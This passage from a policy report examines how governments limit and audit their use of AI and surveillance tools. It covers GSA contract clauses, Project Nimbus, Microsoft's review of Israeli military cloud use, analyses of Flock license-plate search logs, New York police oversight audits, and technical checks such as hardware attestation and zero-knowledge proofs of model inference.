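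In June GSA removed both provisions. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the new license covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and only the commercial features needed to fulfill it. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the change.

The any-lawful-use wording does not appear to have returned in the final text. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists the main changes since June, and the license is not among them. GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison.

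If the June license survived, GSA has created a purpose limit almost by accident. Its strength depends on how specific the statement of work is. An order for "claims summaries" would rule out using the system to rank claimants for fraud investigation, but an order for "AI assistance with the agency's mission" would rule out almost nothing. Vendors' own prohibitions are weaker because, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause takes precedence over any conflicting company policy or terms of service.

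The remaining provisions give the government power over the vendor. The vendor must report a material loss of safety guardrails or accuracy within seven days and accept government tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". The government may suspend the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed a performance problem. No provision requires anyone to give notice when the agency changes how it uses the model.

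The records that would reveal such a change also belong to the government. GSA's final clause defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that show how the government works or support inferences about its nonpublic activities. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test for deciding what information to protect. This protection is reasonable, since a foreign spy could learn a lot from an agency's prompts. But a log showing that a benefits office had started ranking fraud suspects would also fit the definition, and the vendor could hardly publish it.

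The agency often has no contract with the company that built the model. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and gets its model through a click-through agreement it cannot negotiate. Palantir told GSA that holding a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how another company's model behaves was irrational (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). This arrangement also weakens a purpose limit, because the model's developer has to rely on the reseller to pass the limit on to the agency and to complain if the agency ignores it.

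The clause doesn't reach Mobile Fortify or the Pentagon's prototype agreements, because it covers only language models bought through GSA contracts.

The European clauses handle purpose better. The public body defines the system's intended purpose, a task the AI Act leaves to the provider. The supplier has to consider foreseeable misuse, make the system log events automatically and submit to audits, but nobody audits the public body.

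European law can hold public bodies to some limits on use even if the supplier prefers not to enforce its contract. Data protection law requires them to collect personal data for specified purposes, and residents can complain to a regulator if an office reuses the data for something incompatible. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, bodies using high-risk systems will also have to follow the supplier's instructions, and a regulator could then act on a breach of the stated purpose.

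### How agencies write AI contracts

GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at four US departments and agencies and read 44 of the related contracts and agreements. The auditors chose a varied sample, so the findings illustrate problems but don't measure how common they are.

Some purchases had no AI requirement. GSA bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that nobody had asked for. In such cases, there is no written purpose to hold the chatbot to.

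Officials at the imagery agency told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Project Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted the capability quickly. The officials then found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, and they have been adding performance requirements to later contracts. Maven's early contracts may therefore have specified too little to show when it became a strike platform.

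Buying through an existing contract also limits the terms an agency can add. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency needed generative AI to help draft disaster plans. They used an existing contract to meet their deadlines and then could not require the vendor to test the tool after award. The Department of Homeland Security bought a license to use face-matching software across the department, including at airport checkpoints. If such a broad license names no purposes, any office in the department can use the software for something new without another purchase.

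Officials at all the agencies GAO interviewed had trouble defining requirements and contract terms, and said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. None of the four departments and agencies systematically recorded what it had learned. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to start doing so, which might at least help good clauses spread from one office to another.

### Checklists before the purchase

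Other governments have tried to settle the purpose before signing. Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system for administrative decisions. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about precautions. Officials add up the risk points and deduct 15% if the precautions earn at least 80% of the available marks. The result, as a share of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. Departments must publish the assessment and update it when the system's functions or scope change, so in principle the rule covers function creep.

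In practice, departments complete the form for few systems. In 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, published a register of nearly 300 federal AI projects, when the government had published fewer than 30 assessments. Many of the projects did not make administrative decisions and so did not need one. But staff answer the questions about their own project, and a department that doesn't regard its tool as part of a decision doesn't complete the form.

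In Britain the problem is closer to too much advice. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, reviewed 16 laws, policies and guidance documents that local councils could consult when buying AI. It concluded in 2024 that together they did not clearly explain how to buy AI in the public interest and left terms such as fairness largely undefined.

Research on these tools has mostly studied the questions they contain and how many officials complete them. There is little evidence on whether a completed checklist keeps a system to its purpose afterward. The tools are probably most useful for producing a dated description of a system's purpose before the government pays for it. San Diego had no such description when it bought its streetlights.

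### Project Nimbus, a contract that restrains the seller

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud computing, including AI services, to the Israeli government. An Israeli finance ministry lawyer said at the time that the companies could not cut off service in response to a boycott.

In October 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on leaked ministry documents about the deal, known as Project Nimbus. According to the reports, Israeli agencies may use the services for any purpose, as long as they obey Israeli law, respect copyright and do not resell the technology. Even if the companies conclude that an agency has broken their terms of service, they may not suspend or restrict access, and they face financial penalties if they do. If the reports are right, Nimbus goes beyond an any-lawful-use clause because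 it also takes away the seller's usual way of enforcing its own rules.

Google has said that Nimbus is for ordinary government ministries, which agree to Google's terms of service and acceptable-use policy, and that the work is not aimed at sensitive military or intelligence tasks. It denied evading its legal obligations. Amazon mainly addressed a separate allegation, that the companies had agreed to secretly alert Israel when foreign courts obtained its data. It denied having any process for getting around confidentiality orders. Israel's finance ministry said the claim that it makes companies break the law is baseless, and declined to disclose the contract's terms because they are confidential.

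Google's account and the leaked documents conflict less than they appear to. Ministries could agree to a usage policy that the company has given up the right to enforce. The army might also be able to use the contract even if most of its customers are civilian offices. Outsiders cannot tell whether either is true without the text of the contract.

Microsoft, which has no part in Nimbus, kept that right and used it in September 2025. After the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, the company reviewed its own business records, without reading the customer's data, and disabled some of the storage and AI services the unit used. So a supplier can enforce a purpose limit on a government, at least when journalists discover the breach. The effect on the surveillance may have been small, because the Guardian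 also reported that the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon.

### Should the seller have a say?

Defenders of the Pentagon's any-lawful-use terms appealed to democratic authority in the Anthropic dispute, but such terms also have practical advantages. An agency may use models from several companies, each with its own policy that it can rewrite at any time, so officers cannot rely on those policies when they plan. Sellers also often lack the facts to judge a use, because the agency cannot explain why it needs it. And if the law permits a use that it shouldn't, the legislature can change the law for every supplier at once.

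These arguments are strong against letting a company approve uses case by case, but weaker against a short list of prohibitions that both parties sign in advance. Officials who sign such a list are exercising their authority, and they can buy elsewhere if they dislike the terms. Some prohibitions are also closer to technical limits than to moral objections, because the developer knows best where its model fails. The public also may not know what the government considers lawful, as with bulk purchases of Americans' data.

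The US government itself restricts how other governments use the weapons it sells them. The Arms Export Control Act allows their use only for listed purposes, chiefly self-defense and internal security, and American officials check how some of the weapons are used. Because the seller is a government, the analogy doesn't settle whether a company should have the same power.

Drug companies have come closer to enforcing limits on how governments use their products. Several have refused to sell drugs for executions. In July 2018 a Nevada judge halted an execution on the day it was scheduled, after the manufacturer Alvogen argued that the state had obtained its sedative by subterfuge. Opponents of such limits can fairly object that a private company stopped elected officials from pursuing a lawful purpose. Other states looked for new suppliers and passed laws to keep the suppliers' names secret.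 Alvogen could also act because it knew the date and the drug, and the plan to use it was public. A company normally has no such information when an agency puts its chatbot to a new use.

Legislatures should probably set the limits, and contracts should repeat them in terms specific enough to test. Until then, prohibiting specific uses in the contract is a reasonable stopgap.

### A sample purpose clause

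The hypothetical city from the start of this report could put the following in its camera contract.

1. The city may use the cameras, and any data from them, only to count road users and time traffic signals.
2. The city may not use them to identify people or read number plates, for any purpose, or keep video for more than 24 hours.
3. The city may add a use, or change this clause, only after a recorded council vote on a published description.
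4. The vendor must send the log of all searches and exports to the city auditor every three months.
5. Any resident may ask a court to order the city to comply.

Item 1 limits the traffic department to the permitted uses, so the department does not hold the residual rights. Item 3 gives those rights to the council instead of the vendor. Item 2 concerns functions, so a tester can check most of it without knowing anyone's motives.

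| How officials could get around it | What the clause does about it |
| --- | --- |
| Call watching a demonstration "counting pedestrians" | Item 2 still bans identifying anyone in the crowd |
| Copy the video into a police system | Item 1 covers the data as well as the cameras |
| Let the county sheriff do the searching | Nothing; the clause binds only the city |
| Sign a modification that deletes the limit | Item 3 requires a vote, if a court will enforce it |
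| Break the rule and hope that nobody notices | The auditor can check the log, if it is complete |
| Let the contract lapse and buy different cameras | Nothing; only an ordinance would carry over |

Item 5 is the most important and the least certain. English law lets a contract give outsiders the right to enforce it. In the United States, whether a contract can do this depends on the state, and the city's lawyers would probably resist. The city could drop item 5 and put the same limits in an ordinance that gives residents a right to sue.

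The clause could also deprive police of evidence. In 2018 San Diego detectives wanted streetlight video of a killing, and under item 2 that video would have been deleted after a day. A city could add an exception for violent crimes and require a report to the council within a week. The exception would need to list the crimes it covers, because San Diego's police once decided for themselves which crimes were serious.

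A clause for a general chatbot is harder to draft. If it says "only to summarize applications," a caseworker can still ask for a summary of the ten most suspicious ones. A ban on using the model to score, rank or select people for investigation would be clearer, though the software's settings may not be able to enforce it. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will, about other wording in GSA's clause, that contractors and the "relatively educated public" should be able to understand requirements. A caseworker should be able to tell from the clause, before typing a prompt, whether it would break the rules.

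## What can usage logs and audits detect?

Under the sample clause for the city's cameras, the vendor would send the city auditor a log of every search. The auditor would have to tell from the log whether anybody had used the cameras for something other than counting traffic. Journalists, campaigners and inspectors who checked logs from real police systems for misuse have found many questionable searches, mostly by officers who did not try to hide what they were doing.

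### Who writes the reason for a search?

Flock Safety, a US company whose license-plate cameras serve thousands of police agencies, keeps an audit log of searches. The cameras photograph every passing car, and officers can search for a plate or a type of vehicle on their own agency's cameras and often on those of thousands of other agencies. Each log entry includes the agency, the officer's name, the time and the reason for the search, according to Suncoast Searchlight, a Florida news organization.

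The software fills in the agency, name and time, but the officer types the reason. This means the only field that describes a search's purpose comes from the person whose purpose is in question. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) found that officers usually enter a few words and sometimes only one. The recorded name may not show who ran or requested the search, because local officers have run searches for federal immigration agents and have lent them logins.

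A chatbot's log can hold better evidence of purpose, because the prompt usually describes the task. If a caseworker asks a model for the ten most suspicious applicants, the log shows the misuse. But an auditor who reads prompts also sees residents' confidential details, which is one reason some suppliers have software sort prompts by topic instead.

### What the Flock logs contained

EFF used public records requests to obtain logs of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. One department's log can cover much of the country because officers commonly search thousands of networks at once. Suncoast Searchlight, for example, used logs from Danville, Illinois, to study Florida police.

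Reporters merged the Danville files, removed duplicates, kept only the Florida agencies and searched the reason field for words such as "immigration", "border patrol" and "ice". They excluded words like "police", which contains "ice". An outside data journalist repeated the analysis. The Florida Highway Patrol used these terms far more than any other agency in the state, especially during an immigration crackdown in April 2025.

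Analysts have used similar methods on several subjects.

| Subject | Searches found | Agencies | Possible innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immigration | More than 4,000 nationwide, in 404 Media's count of May 2025 | State and local police in many states | Joint criminal cases with federal agents |
| Protests | Hundreds | More than 50 | Crimes at protests, or threats against protesters |
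| Romani people, often by an ethnic slur | Hundreds | More than 80 | Some officers also named a suspected crime |
| Job applicants or employees | At least 16 | At least 4 | Careless wording |

The figures for Romani people and for employment checks come from separate EFF analyses of the logs. EFF found that officers who used anti-Romani terms often mentioned no suspected crime. It also asked the police in Davidson, North Carolina, about a search labeled "Employment Background". The chief blamed a "poor choice of words" and said the department did not use plate readers for hiring. If that is true, a proper search looked improper in the log.

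The protest searches are also mixed. Police in Tempe, Arizona, gave "ATL No Kings Protest" as the reason for three searches of 425 networks ("ATL" means "attempt to locate", and No Kings was a national protest movement against the Trump administration). They were apparently looking for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period, which could include many drivers whom nobody suspected of anything. By contrast, a Wichita officer ran 22 searches after a tip that someone meant to harm protesters.

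Border Patrol agents ran seven searches for a driver who had raised a middle finger at their vehicles, and entered "assault on agent" as the reason. EFF counts these among searches aimed at the agency's critics. The agents alleged that the driver had also forced one of their vehicles to brake hard, and federal prosecutors charged him. Someone with only the log could not tell whether the gesture or the braking had prompted the searches.

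EFF wants cities to shut these networks down, so it is not a neutral reader of ambiguous entries. Its basic finding is still solid, because the officers typed the word "protest" themselves. 404 Media's *Cops Used Flock to Monitor No Kings Protests Around the Country* reported the findings from the same records.

The larger weakness of a keyword search is that it misses searches with vague reasons, such as "investigation" or "suspect". About 20% of the reasons were this vague, so nobody can classify roughly 2.4 million searches from the log. Flock has said it will require officers to select a specific crime, which would make the entries easier to count. But an officer with something to hide could choose a plausible crime from the list, and the change might also remove the frank one-word reasons that led analysts to the protest searches.

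### The contracts that ended

In August 2025 the Illinois secretary of state announced that an official audit had found that Flock let Customs and Border Protection search Illinois plate data, although state law restricts sharing it for immigration enforcement. According to EFF, Border Patrol had access during a trial in the first half of 2025, and Flock says it has since paused that access.

Pflugerville, Texas, canceled its $87,500 Flock camera contract after a resident found that 459 outside agencies had searched the city's cameras 1.6 million times, as Petrovich (2026) reported in *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*. A nationwide search counts once in every network it covers, so most of these officers were probably not interested in Pflugerville. Residents could still object that hundreds of agencies had access to cameras their city was paying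 for.

More than 55 localities ended contracts with Flock Safety in the year to July 2026, according to an American Civil Liberties Union count in Curl (2026), *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*. Secure Justice, another campaign group, counted 214 cities and counties that had ended contracts since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026 alone, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace*. The Los Angeles police ended their contract, at least temporarily, while they reviewed concerns about data, according to ABC7 Los Angeles's *Opponents and privacy advocates react after LAPD ends its contract* (2026).

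Tempe shut off all 33 of its readers in August and will not hire another company to replace them, according to *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* (Centers, 2026). It is unclear how much the protest searches influenced that decision. Cancellations like Tempe's show that the logs became a political problem for the company, but they don't measure misuse, since a city can drop a vendor over price or reputation.

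Flock introduced new auditing and accountability controls on August 13, 2026, in response to the criticism, according to *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns* (Duffy, 2026). Better controls would not settle who maintains the log. Have I Been Flocked, a website critical of the company, alleges that Flock edited an entry in a supposedly unchangeable log to add a note that a search had not broken state bans on immigration searches. Nobody appears to have confirmed the allegation independently. Cities could check for such edits themselves if they received daily copies of the log.

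### How many entries does an auditor have to read?

Most auditors can't read millions of entries, so they draw a random sample. Suppose 1% of searches are off-purpose and the auditor reads 300. Each entry has a 99% chance of being proper, so the chance that all 300 are proper is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. The chance of drawing at least one improper search is therefore

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

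This assumes that the auditor recognizes an improper search on sight. If only one in ten of them looks wrong in the log, because the other officers typed "investigation", then just 0.1% of all entries will raise suspicion. The chance of drawing at least one of those is

1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%.

| Situation | Chance that 300 entries include one that looks wrong | Entries needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
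| 1% off-purpose, all look wrong | 95% | 299 |
| 1% off-purpose, one in ten looks wrong | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 500 openly labeled protest searches among 12 million | About 1% | About 72,000 |

The last row uses 500 for EFF's "hundreds". A random sample would almost certainly have missed those searches, but a search of the logs for one word could find them all. Sampling works better for misuse that is common but varied, which no list of keywords would catch. Both methods are poor at finding misuse that is rare and mislabeled.

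It is also easy to conclude too much from a clean sample. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in 300 entries can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all entries look suspicious. But if only one in ten improper searches looks suspicious, the true rate of misuse could still be almost 10%.

The best remedy is to open the case file behind each sampled entry and check that it supports the reason the officer typed. If the files are accurate and 1% of entries are improper, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 300 goes back up to 95%, though reading 300 files takes much longer than reading 300 log lines. Auditors can also look for patterns in the fields that officers don't type. For example, they should question an officer who looks up the same car every night for a month with no case number, whatever reason the officer gave.

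These methods cannot find a use that was never logged. To find missing records, an auditor has to start from events outside the log. The New York City Comptroller (2025) did this for police body cameras by sampling incidents and looking for the footage, and found none for 36% of them. An auditor of a face-recognition tool could start from a sample of arrests and check whether officers had logged the searches that led to them.

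### Microsoft checks a customer without reading its files

A supplier has evidence that a city auditor lacks, such as bills and its staff's messages, but it may have promised not to look at the customer's data. Microsoft examined the Israeli military's use of its technology twice in 2025 and reached different results.

Microsoft's first review followed complaints from employees and the public about the war in Gaza. The company interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's military had used the company's technology to harm people or had broken its terms of service. It added that it could not see how customers use Microsoft software on their own servers, or what Israel's defense ministry does on other companies' clouds.

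The second review followed the Guardian's August 6 report that Palestinians' phone calls were stored on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and nine days after the report the company announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would conduct the review. The investigators worked from financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

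By September 25, Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, and it cut off some of both as a result. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), the company's president, Brad Smith, thanked the Guardian, writing that its sources "had information we could not access".

Both reviews relied on the company's own records and employees, and the Guardian's allegation probably explains why their results differed. From it, the second team knew which unit, what kind of data and which service to look into, whereas the first team had to search for harm in general. A supplier's records seem much better for confirming a specific accusation than for discovering a problem.

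Storage bills, for example, can't confirm what kind of data a customer is storing. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), leaked documents put the Israeli military data on Microsoft's Dutch servers at 11,500 terabytes. That is enough space for about 400 million hours of audio at ordinary telephone quality (64 kilobits per second), but it could also hold drone video or years of office backups, and it is unclear whether all the data belonged to the one unit. The volume is therefore consistent with the allegation but doesn't confirm it.

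Microsoft closed the matter in 2026 with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which left its factual findings unchanged. The company promised tighter checks before national security contracts, a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries, and a new channel for anonymous reports. It did not name the services it had disabled, although EFF had called on it to do so. According to Lawfare, Israeli news outlets quoted military officials as saying that the unit had backed up its data before losing access.

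Microsoft's headquarters may also have lacked information from its own staff. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the head of the Israeli subsidiary left after a company investigation into its work with the defense ministry. According to The Decoder's summary of the Globes reporting, a central question was whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems.

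### The New York police and the audit that could not be done

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act of 2020 (POST Act) requires the New York Police Department (NYPD) to publish an "impact and use policy" for each surveillance technology, describing what it can do, the rules for using it and who else may get the data. The police inspector general, who works in the city's Department of Investigation, must audit every year whether the NYPD follows these policies.

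For the first review, the inspector general's staff read all 36 policies, interviewed police officials and outside experts, and closely studied the policies on plate readers, face recognition and social-network analysis. They concluded that they could not do the audit. According to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report* (2022), the police had mostly complied with the duty to publish, but much of the text was boilerplate repeated across policies, so the staff had little to compare practice with. Many policies did not make clear which agencies could receive data or how long the police kept it.

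The police had also grouped different tools under one policy, treating Digidog, a four-legged robot, as covered by their policy on "situational awareness cameras". This allowed them to start using a new tool without the 90 days' public notice that the law requires. The single inventory entry for three different uses of the IRS's audit-selection tool has the same effect.

The inspector general issued two more reviews in 2024. The first covered five technologies that the police had introduced in 2023, none of which had received its own new policy. The second covered drones and went further by comparing the policy with operating manuals and purchasing documents. The policy did not mention that the drones could fly autonomously, map areas in three dimensions or carry an attachment for breaking windows, according to *DOI's Office of the Inspector General* (New York City Department of Investigation,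 2024). The police had also written that one technical unit operated and supervised every flight, although several other units ran their own drones.

That finding concerns the capabilities that were deployed. The inspector general could not reach a conclusion about how they were used, because the police had supplied flight records for only one bureau, the one that polices the subway.

Strauber (2025), in *Testimony of DOI Commissioner Jocelyn E. Strauber on the POST Act*, told the city council that the full yearly audit, which would mean checking three dozen policies covering more than 80 technologies, was "not feasible". Her office instead picks the technologies of greatest public concern each year, which is sensible but leaves most of the 80-plus technologies unexamined.

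The police have responded better than this history suggests. The NYPD (2025) accepted all ten drone recommendations, and by February 2026 it had updated all its policies. The inspector general's latest status list, in *DOI's Office of the Inspector General* (New York City Department of Investigation, 2026), shows seven of the ten as implemented and three as partly implemented. In 2025 the city also amended the law to require police to log each transfer of surveillance data to an outside body and audit their use of face recognition. The police are working on both.

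However, the police have rejected several recommendations about evidence of use. They won't add to their policies any way to track whether officers use each technology as described. They won't give the inspector general the data access and retention rules in their vendor contracts. They also refused to stop their video unit from logging boilerplate reasons for recording public gatherings, so that log has the same weakness as Flock's reason field. More detailed records would take officers' time and could expose tactics if they became public, but an inspector could review them confidentially.

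Even a good log audit would have missed some serious errors. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* describes Trevis Williams, whom police arrested in April 2025 after using face recognition in a public-lewdness case. Williams says he is eight inches taller than the man they were looking for. Police say the tool is for identifying suspects, so the search would have looked proper in any log.

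The inspector general's office has also lost capacity. Its head resigned in December 2025, and an acting inspector general signed the 2026 report. Streetsblog NYC's *Mayor Mamdani Is Not Doing Enough on NYPD Oversight* (2026) complained in May that the office had released no findings on new police practices since January 2025.

### Six ways to find out

| Route | Who starts it | What they can see | Example |
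| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal audit | The agency | Logs, case files, staff | The face-recognition audits that New York law now requires |
| Outside inspector | An official, by law or at a council's request | What the agency hands over | The New York drone review |
| Supplier review | The supplier, often after press reports | Bills, its own messages, sometimes logs | Microsoft's second review |
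| Information request | Anyone | Records the agency finds and agrees to release | The Flock logs |
| Leak | An insider | Whatever that person can reach | The Mobile Fortify emails |
| Lawsuit | Someone whom a court will hear | What a judge orders the agency to release | The Legal Aid case below |

Internal auditors have the best access, but they report to the people whose conduct they are checking, so they have the least reason to look. An outside inspector is more independent, and a contract can give a public body's auditors rights over the supplier's records too. But the New York reviews show that an inspector depends on what the agency provides.

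Information requests are slow when an agency resists. In 2020, the Legal Aid Society, which provides free legal help in New York, asked the police for contracts from a secret fund they had used since 2007 to buy face recognition and other surveillance tools. The police said the request was too burdensome, partly because they kept the files on paper. Two courts ruled against them, but by November 2025 they had released only 571 of roughly 165,000 pages. Requesters got Flock's logs much faster, partly because thousands of agencies use the same system and only one has to cooperate.

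Leaks and press reports supply the specific accusation that other routes often lack, as the Guardian did for Microsoft, but they can't be scheduled, and an insider may see only a fragment. A formal referral can also supply one. Fox 5 New York's *NYPD agrees to stricter practices on immigration enforcement* reports that New York's investigators, at the request of two city council leaders, examined whether police had helped federal immigration agents in breach of local law, and found one officer who had. They concluded that the department complied overall, which is more reassuring than a clean sample of log entries would be, because the investigators were looking for one kind of breach.

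This suggests two changes to item 4 of the hypothetical city's clause. The auditor should be able to open the case file behind any search, and should choose which files to check without telling the police in advance. The city should also publish the log, with names and plates removed, so that a resident like the one in Pflugerville can look for patterns the auditor didn't think to check.

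## What can technical checks prove about a deployed model?

A search log records who used a system and when, but usually not which software was running or what else that software could do. In the hypothetical city, the benefits office declares that its AI assistant is for summarizing applications and promises not to use it to score, rank or select people for investigation. An outsider would want to know whether the assistant is the model that was evaluated, whether it can do the declared task and none of the excluded ones, and whether staff use it as declared.

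Some technical checks on these points are far more mature than others. In the table, "deployed" means customers or suppliers already use a method in ordinary service, "demonstrated" means researchers have built a working version, and "proposed" means it exists mainly on paper.

| Method | What it can show | Who learns the result | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attestation | Which model and software a server loaded | Anyone the operator allows to check | Deployed on some cloud services |
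| Attested test scores | Which model earned a score | The public, if the signed result goes in an open log | Demonstrated |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a particular model produced an output | Anyone who has the proof | Demonstrated |
| Acceptance and refusal tests | How the model handled the test requests | The buyer and its testers | Deployed |
| Request classification | Which requests fall into a listed category | The supplier, the buyer or both | Deployed |
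| Usage summaries | The common kinds of request | The supplier, and whoever it tells | Deployed for consumer chatbots |
| Computing patterns | The rough type of work | The cloud provider | Deployed for billing, proposed for oversight |
| Treaty verification | Whether a state follows rules on large-scale AI | Other states | Proposed |

### Is it the model that somebody evaluated?

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about what is running on it. For the city's assistant, it could work like this.

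1. An evaluator tests the model and computes a fingerprint of its files with a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one number in the file produces a completely different string.
2. The operator starts the server in a protected mode, called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts this part of the memory, so even the cloud company that owns the machine cannot read or alter what runs there.
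3. A startup program compares the model's files with the evaluator's fingerprints and loads them only if they match.
4. The chip measures the software it has loaded, including the startup program and its list of fingerprints, and signs the measurement with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer.
5. An outside checker confirms the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value.

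*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service with such a startup check. The check covers the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), its configuration and its tokenizer, which splits text into pieces. If a vendor replaced the city's model under the same contract, the fingerprint would no longer match, and the city could insist on a new evaluation.

The protection slows a model down only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of under 7% for a language model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion. Model size used to be a bigger obstacle, because large models run across several graphics processors (GPUs). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identified the lack of support for more than one GPU as the method's central limitation. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remove this limitation within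 a single system by encrypting the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

Few AI services offer the check, though. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared services from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that none let customers verify the model this way through its ordinary interface. Ansari attributes this to the suppliers' product decisions rather than missing technology. The comparison left out Microsoft, whose Azure cloud does offer such a service. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft publishes a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the supporting software and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions).

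That paper proposes a similar arrangement for scoring government grant applications. An independent verifier would compare the running system with a public list of fingerprints for the approved model and prompts. Including the prompts is a good idea, because a new standing instruction could turn the city's summarizer into a ranking tool without changing the model.

A fingerprint of the model does not cover connected databases and tools, which can also change what a system does. Ansari notes that a modest model can become a powerful agent once developers give it tools and memory, so evaluating the model alone may be a poor guide to the finished system. Attestation checks only whether a declaration is correct, so it cannot detect a second assistant that the city never declared.

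### Tying a test score to a model

Suppliers often won't hand over a model's weights, and evaluators often won't reveal their test questions, because the supplier could train the model on them. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) had both sides load encrypted files into protected hardware. The hardware runs the test and signs a result that includes fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. The signed result goes into a public log. When somebody later uses the model, the hardware first checks that it is the one that was tested, then returns a signed record linking the model, its score, the request and the answer. A benefits applicant's lawyer could take such a record to a regulator.

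The prototype was slow because it ran on ordinary processors. Its compressed model, which had 8 billion weights, produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, while a less compressed version on a GPU produced 202. The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the GPU version. It also scored lower on a general-knowledge test, 51.4% compared with 58.9%. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on protected GPUs to cut the overhead to as little as five times.

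Newer work extends the idea to systems made of several models. *KNOX* (2026) hashes the weights once per run and each input and output as it occurs, so that nobody can silently swap any of the models that plan, carry out or judge a task. It also limits an agent's permissions for a task to what its chosen tools need, and produces a signed record of those permissions. That record could show a city that the assistant had no access to the police database on a given day.

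All these schemes require trust in the hardware maker, and researchers have found vulnerabilities in several makers' hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on more than one company's hardware, so that each party can choose which signature to believe. But a flaw in any one company's hardware could then leak the weights or the questions.

### Proofs that don't depend on the hardware

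A zero-knowledge proof lets somebody show that a calculation was correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The supplier publishes a commitment to its model's weights, which is a fingerprint it can later use to prove things about them. It then attaches a proof to each answer, showing that the committed model produced it from the given request. This method relies on mathematics rather than on trust in a chip company, which could matter to someone who suspects that the company and a government might cooperate.

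The checker can do far less computation than the model did. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. In a method called sumcheck, the checker sends the prover a random number each round, which halves the number of terms left. A sum of 2^20 terms, about a million, takes 20 rounds. A prover with a wrong total would almost certainly give an inconsistent reply in one of them.

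Proving takes far more computation than running the model, because the prover must account for every intermediate value in a form of exact arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for. The figures below come from Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, except those for the model with 7 billion weights, which come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The tests used different hardware and settings, so they give only a rough comparison.

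| Model | Weights | Cost of proving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 1 minute for up to 174 tokens |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run; 2.4 seconds to check |
| A 13-billion model | 13 billion | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 1 second for 53 tokens |

The company Attestable achieved the last figure on a single GPU, and it is faster than most people read. Ansari wrote in September 2026 that proofs for the most advanced models cost orders of magnitude too much to sell. That may still be true of the largest models, but it looks too pessimistic for midsize ones.

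Alternatives that need less computation check less. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* has the supplier commit to all the values in a run, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveal only those along one path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds. The assurance is statistical, like that from an auditor reading a sample of log entries.

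A valid proof shows only that the committed model ran. Xia and colleagues warn that it does not prove the model was large, so somebody still has to evaluate the committed weights. That evaluation has to cover the version the government uses. A supplier that trains a special edition for a government, such as OpenAI's "Mission Models" for the Pentagon, creates new weights with a new fingerprint, and test results for the public version don't automatically carry over. Proofs can cover the extra training too, but proving one training step takes about a thousand times as long as running it.

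### Can it do what the city declared, and nothing else?

Buyers use an acceptance test to decide whether to take delivery. Testers usually base it on the specification, but they can also base it on the declared purpose and add refusal tests, which check that the system refuses requests for excluded uses.

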